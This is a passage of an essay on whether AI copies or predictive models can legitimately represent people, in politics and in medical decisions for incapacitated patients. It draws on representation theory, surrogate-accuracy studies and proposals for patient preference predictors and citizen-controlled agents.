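A copy that predicts a person's views accurately isn't thereby authorised to represent her. Likewise, a councillor who misjudges every voter in her ward still holds her seat legitimately. Acceptance also has to come from the right people. The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld says that a representative is anyone the relevant audience accepts as one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this allows for undemocratic representation. If the council accepts the copy, the copy represents the woman in Rehfeld's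 sense whether or not she agrees.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* separates acting for someone from portraying someone as something. A lawyer acts for a client, while a biography might portray the same client as a miser. Predicting that a woman opposes a tax portrays her as an opponent of it. The prediction can be completely accurate without giving anyone the right to vote in her place. The outcome-based definition that Jarrett and colleagues proposed covers how well a proxy performs, but not who authorized it.

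Pitkin also doubts that exact imitation is the right aim. Suppose Jones, who is bad with numbers, sends someone to a financial conference in his place. Jones himself would have panicked at the figures and probably made the wrong decision. His representative has no duty to do the same, so Pitkin concludes that "even representing one man is not a matter of imitation". Behaviour cloning, however, would train a model to make the decision Jones would have made in his panic.

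### Delegates and trustees

If Jones's representative shouldn't imitate him, she can do either what he wants or what is good for him. Political theorists call a representative who follows people's expressed preferences a delegate, and one who follows her own judgement of what is best a trustee. The most famous defender of trustees is Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century British politician. He told the voters of Bristol that a member, once chosen, belonged to Parliament and owed his duty to the whole nation. As Pitkin reads him, Burke thought representatives serve interests, which exist regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

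The woman never gave the copy any instructions, so its role is less like a delegate's than like a position Pitkin places between the two extremes. In that position, a representative does what she thinks people would want until they tell her otherwise, and then obeys. The council's copy predicts perfectly what the woman would want, but she has no way to tell it otherwise.

A copy makes a worse trustee. If the woman misreads the revised carbon tax and still opposes it, even though it would leave her better off, a trustee could vote yes on her behalf and explain why, but an accurate copy has to vote no. A designer could instruct the model to vote for her interests instead, but the vote would then depend on the model's judgement of what is good for her, and held-out questions about her opinions can't test that judgement.

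Pitkin would judge a representative who goes against people's wishes by the reasons that representative gives. A model can write out reasons, but it can't lose office for giving bad ones, so the people who chose to use it would have to answer for them.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Medical ethicists have developed this debate in detail for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive with artificial feeding.

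In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who can't make her own decisions is supposed to choose what she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that following that decision is right. A better predictor helps answer the question but doesn't help justify the moral claim.

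Relatives are often wrong about which treatments a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies of 2,595 patients, each paired with a surrogate, usually a relative. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and the surrogates guessed their answers correctly about 68% of the time. They were right 79% of the time for situations involving the patient's current health and 58% for dementia, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*.

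Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would assign. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed them were more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Husbands, wives and children did no better than a rule based on what most Americans want, just as digital twins often do no better than the item mean. Relatives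 may still know something about the individual that the rule misses. A daughter may know that her father is an exception, but lose that advantage by making mistakes in other predictions.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using large surveys to predict patients' wishes from traits such as age, sex and religion. Ten years later Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material about the individual patient. This could include emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. The model would also predict how the patient would want others to reach the decision, and how sure the patient would be.

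Nobody has yet shown that such a model works. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they are still working on a prototype. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the closest test so far, and it applied other machine-learning methods to survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its predictions were up to 70.6% accurate, close to the relatives' 68%, but the people and questions were different, so the two figures can't show whether those methods predict better than relatives do.

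Earp and colleagues suggest that a model based on interviews might reach about 85%, the figure from the first version of Park and colleagues' study. But that figure is adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the relatives' 68% is a raw score. The copies' raw score was hardly any higher than 68%, so on this evidence they have little of the expected advantage over relatives.

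### Is a correct prediction enough?

Critics of the 2014 proposal objected that even if the predictor were right about S, its prediction would rest on the wrong reasons. If most young women in her condition would refuse the feeding, S might still not see that as a reason to refuse it herself. A personalised model could instead draw on what S herself wrote and did.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this works only if S's records contain something relevant. If they do, her family and doctors should read it directly, because fine-tuning loses when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. Otherwise, the model relies on patterns among other people, while its output still looks personal. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them word for word, with dates and sources.

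The dilemma leaves out cases where the evidence is relevant but indirect. In Park and colleagues' study, for example, an answer could be inferred from the interviews far more often than it was stated in them. A search tool could find a patient's remarks about risk, religion or dependence on others, but someone would still have to work out what those remarks imply about whether the patient would want a feeding tube. Marchegiani would leave that to the family and doctors. Relatives often guess wrong, so a model's inference might help them, provided they can also see the remarks it is based on.

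Another objection is that a model can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't require this of relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse the feeding, he could report her wish without understanding it, and few people would think he had failed to respect her. This is a good reply, but it relies on S having told him her wish, whereas a model may predict her view on something she never considered.

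Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, base their main argument on this difference. They set out a widely accepted order of priority in medicine:

- what a competent patient decides now
- what the patient decided in advance, for example in a written directive
- what the patient would probably want
- what is in the patient's best interest

A predictor belongs on the third level, however accurate it is, for two reasons. The first is that a directive is more direct evidence of what the patient wants, though this would no longer matter if predictions were perfect. The second, which would still apply, is that signing a directive, like signing a contract, is making a decision. The philosophers Buchanan and Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A correct prediction that someone would have signed doesn't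 mean that they made that decision.

Voting works the same way. If a pollster could forecast every ballot perfectly, the authorities would know who was going to win, but only the ballots could put anyone in office. Until a voter casts her ballot, she is free to vote differently from how she or anyone else expected.

Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. They defend the predictor by arguing that directives are often missing or don't cover the situation, so without a model, a relative would usually have to predict what the person wants. They would also let people decide in advance whether to use the predictor and which of their data it may draw on. Using it for someone who has agreed to this carries out that person's own decision.

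Some people care about who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 surrogates (people who had made decisions for a patient) supported the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences, but many thought surrogates should control how it is used. Some feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care.

One critic returned to the problem of Jones at the conference, asking whether the predictor should aim at what the patient would actually choose or at what fits their deeper values. Earp and colleagues favour deeper values. They say doctors shouldn't withhold a drip just because the patient would have refused it out of a terror of needles. That is a sensible policy, but it makes accuracy much harder to define. Researchers can check a predicted choice against a real one, at least in imagined situations,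 whereas predicting someone's deeper values requires judging which of their wishes count.

Politics differs from this case in two ways. The woman with the commute can speak for herself, unlike S, so the council doesn't need to fall back on the third level. Her vote also affects other people, while the decision about S's treatment mostly affects S. Other citizens therefore have their own claims on how the council decides, even if she is happy to leave her vote to a copy.

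### Which objections would accuracy answer?

Lazar and Manuali set aside the errors of present models and ask whether proxies that worked well would serve democracy. They judge such proxies by six values: equality, authorisation, participation, the peaceful settlement of conflicts, the chance to change one's views through contact with others, and better decisions from pooling what people know. Even so, some of their objections would disappear if the proxies were good enough.

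One objection is that proxies treat people's preferences as fixed. Lazar and Manuali allow that repeated rounds of questions could solve this. A copy that accurately predicted how the woman responds to new facts would also switch to yes when told about the $500 payment. Today's copies may well fail to do this, but that would be a failure of prediction.

Copies' judgements may also be too similar. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority can be right much more often than its members if their errors are independent. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. If 101 copies all give the same model's judgement, and that judgement is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. But copies that reproduced each person's judgement exactly would also reproduce the differences between people, and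 their majority would be right as often as the voters' majority.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that the losers of a vote need a good reason to accept the result. Everyone can understand a majority vote and watch the count. If copies voted, the count could be just as open, but nobody could inspect how a model arrived at each vote. Accurate copies would solve this only if people could check their accuracy. Suppose officials asked 1,000 people whether they agreed with their copies' votes. Since people often change their own answers within minutes, a couple of hundred might disagree even if the copies were perfect. After a close vote, the losing side would have good reason to cite those disagreements.

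The objection about changing one's views still applies even if copies respond to arguments exactly as people do. Suppose perfect copies of the Republicans at the Dallas deliberative poll had held the discussions in their place. The copies would also have become more willing to admit refugees, but the people themselves would have kept their old opinions. A government that followed the copies would be acting on views that those people had not come to hold.

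Real deliberative polls have a similar problem, because most of the country doesn't take part in them. But the people who went to Dallas could explain to their neighbours why they had changed their minds. Lazar and Manuali think that coming to see an issue from an opponent's side by dealing with that person directly is valuable in itself, and accurate simulation can't provide that experience.

They add that nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent, and that people come up with original proposals by taking part in public life. These are real losses, but they don't show that a copy fails to represent anyone, since elected representatives also spare people the trouble of taking part. How much people lose depends on what the copy replaces. The woman loses little if it votes on a thousand minor regulations she would never have read, but she could lose more if it takes her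 place at a public meeting.

### A copy that its owner controls

The case for copies begins with how little elected representatives know about the people they represent. A representative with 700,000 constituents would need nearly six years of full-time work to give each of them one minute. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent people badly and that AI agents could probably follow individual preferences more faithfully. Individual copies would also avoid Pitkin's puzzle of how one representative could speak or bargain as if she were several hundred thousand constituents.

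This is a strong argument for giving representatives better information, but a weaker one for replacing them, because they also negotiate, explain their decisions and face voters at the next election. If a party's copies all voted for a disastrous law, it wouldn't be clear whom voters should remove.

César Hidalgo's idea of augmented democracy avoids part of this problem by giving each citizen their own agent. If the woman appoints her agent and can read what it does, overrule it and switch it off, she has authorised it and can hold it to account. The agent then fits Pitkin's intermediate position, since it acts on its best guess until she instructs it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued that people can rely less on punishing representatives if they select ones who already want the same things. An agent with a long record of matching its owner's views could meet that standard,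 as long as its owner selects it.

These powers protect only the people who use them. Few users of the Habermolt website ever revised what their agents had written. Commentators on the medical proposal suggested a stronger safeguard, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive and the patient corrects and approves it while still able to. An agent could likewise fill in a ballot that counts only once the agent's owner approves it, so that the owner is the one voting and the agent is her assistant.

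But approval takes time, which is what augmented democracy was supposed to save. At one minute each, checking a thousand draft votes a year would take almost 17 hours, and many people would probably approve them all without reading them. A reasonable compromise would let agents act alone on minor questions and require approval on serious ones. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's use of force than for how a chatbot should talk.

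A person's control over her agent doesn't settle what she owes to others. If she goes to a meeting herself, a neighbour can talk to her and try to change her mind about a tax. If she sends the agent instead, he can at best change how it votes, and her own opinion will stay the same.

### People who are missing

Copies may seem most useful for people who have no time to take part. Suppose a fifth of a town's residents work at night, and the council holds an evening hearing about bus timetables. Sixty people come, none of them night workers. The council adds 15 simulated night workers to make up a fifth of the 75 voices.

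If the predictions are good, the new timetable may suit night workers better than it would have otherwise. But the council's records now show a balanced hearing, although no night workers attended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what gets left out as one component of any representation, and here the copies hide it. Before the council added them, the night workers' absence was easy to see, which might have put pressure on the council to hold a hearing at another time.

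Even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't fully answer this objection. The council would still choose which groups to simulate and what to ask them, while real night workers could raise a problem that wasn't on the agenda, such as an unlit bus stop. Current errors add to the problem, because the disadvantaged groups whose views Ratto's models predicted least accurately may also be the hardest to bring to a hearing.

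The case for a stand-in is stronger for people who can't take part, such as patients with advanced dementia. A model could draw on what they said and wrote earlier, as the medical predictor would. That isn't possible for infants or future generations, because they have no earlier views to copy. The medical standard in such cases is the patient's best interest, and applying it calls for a trustee who can defend their judgement in public.

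Night workers can speak for themselves if the council makes it possible. The council could use the copies before the hearing to find out which absent groups are likely to object to the timetable, then hold a second session when those people are free. It could also publish the simulated answers separately, so that nobody mistakes them for answers from people who attended.
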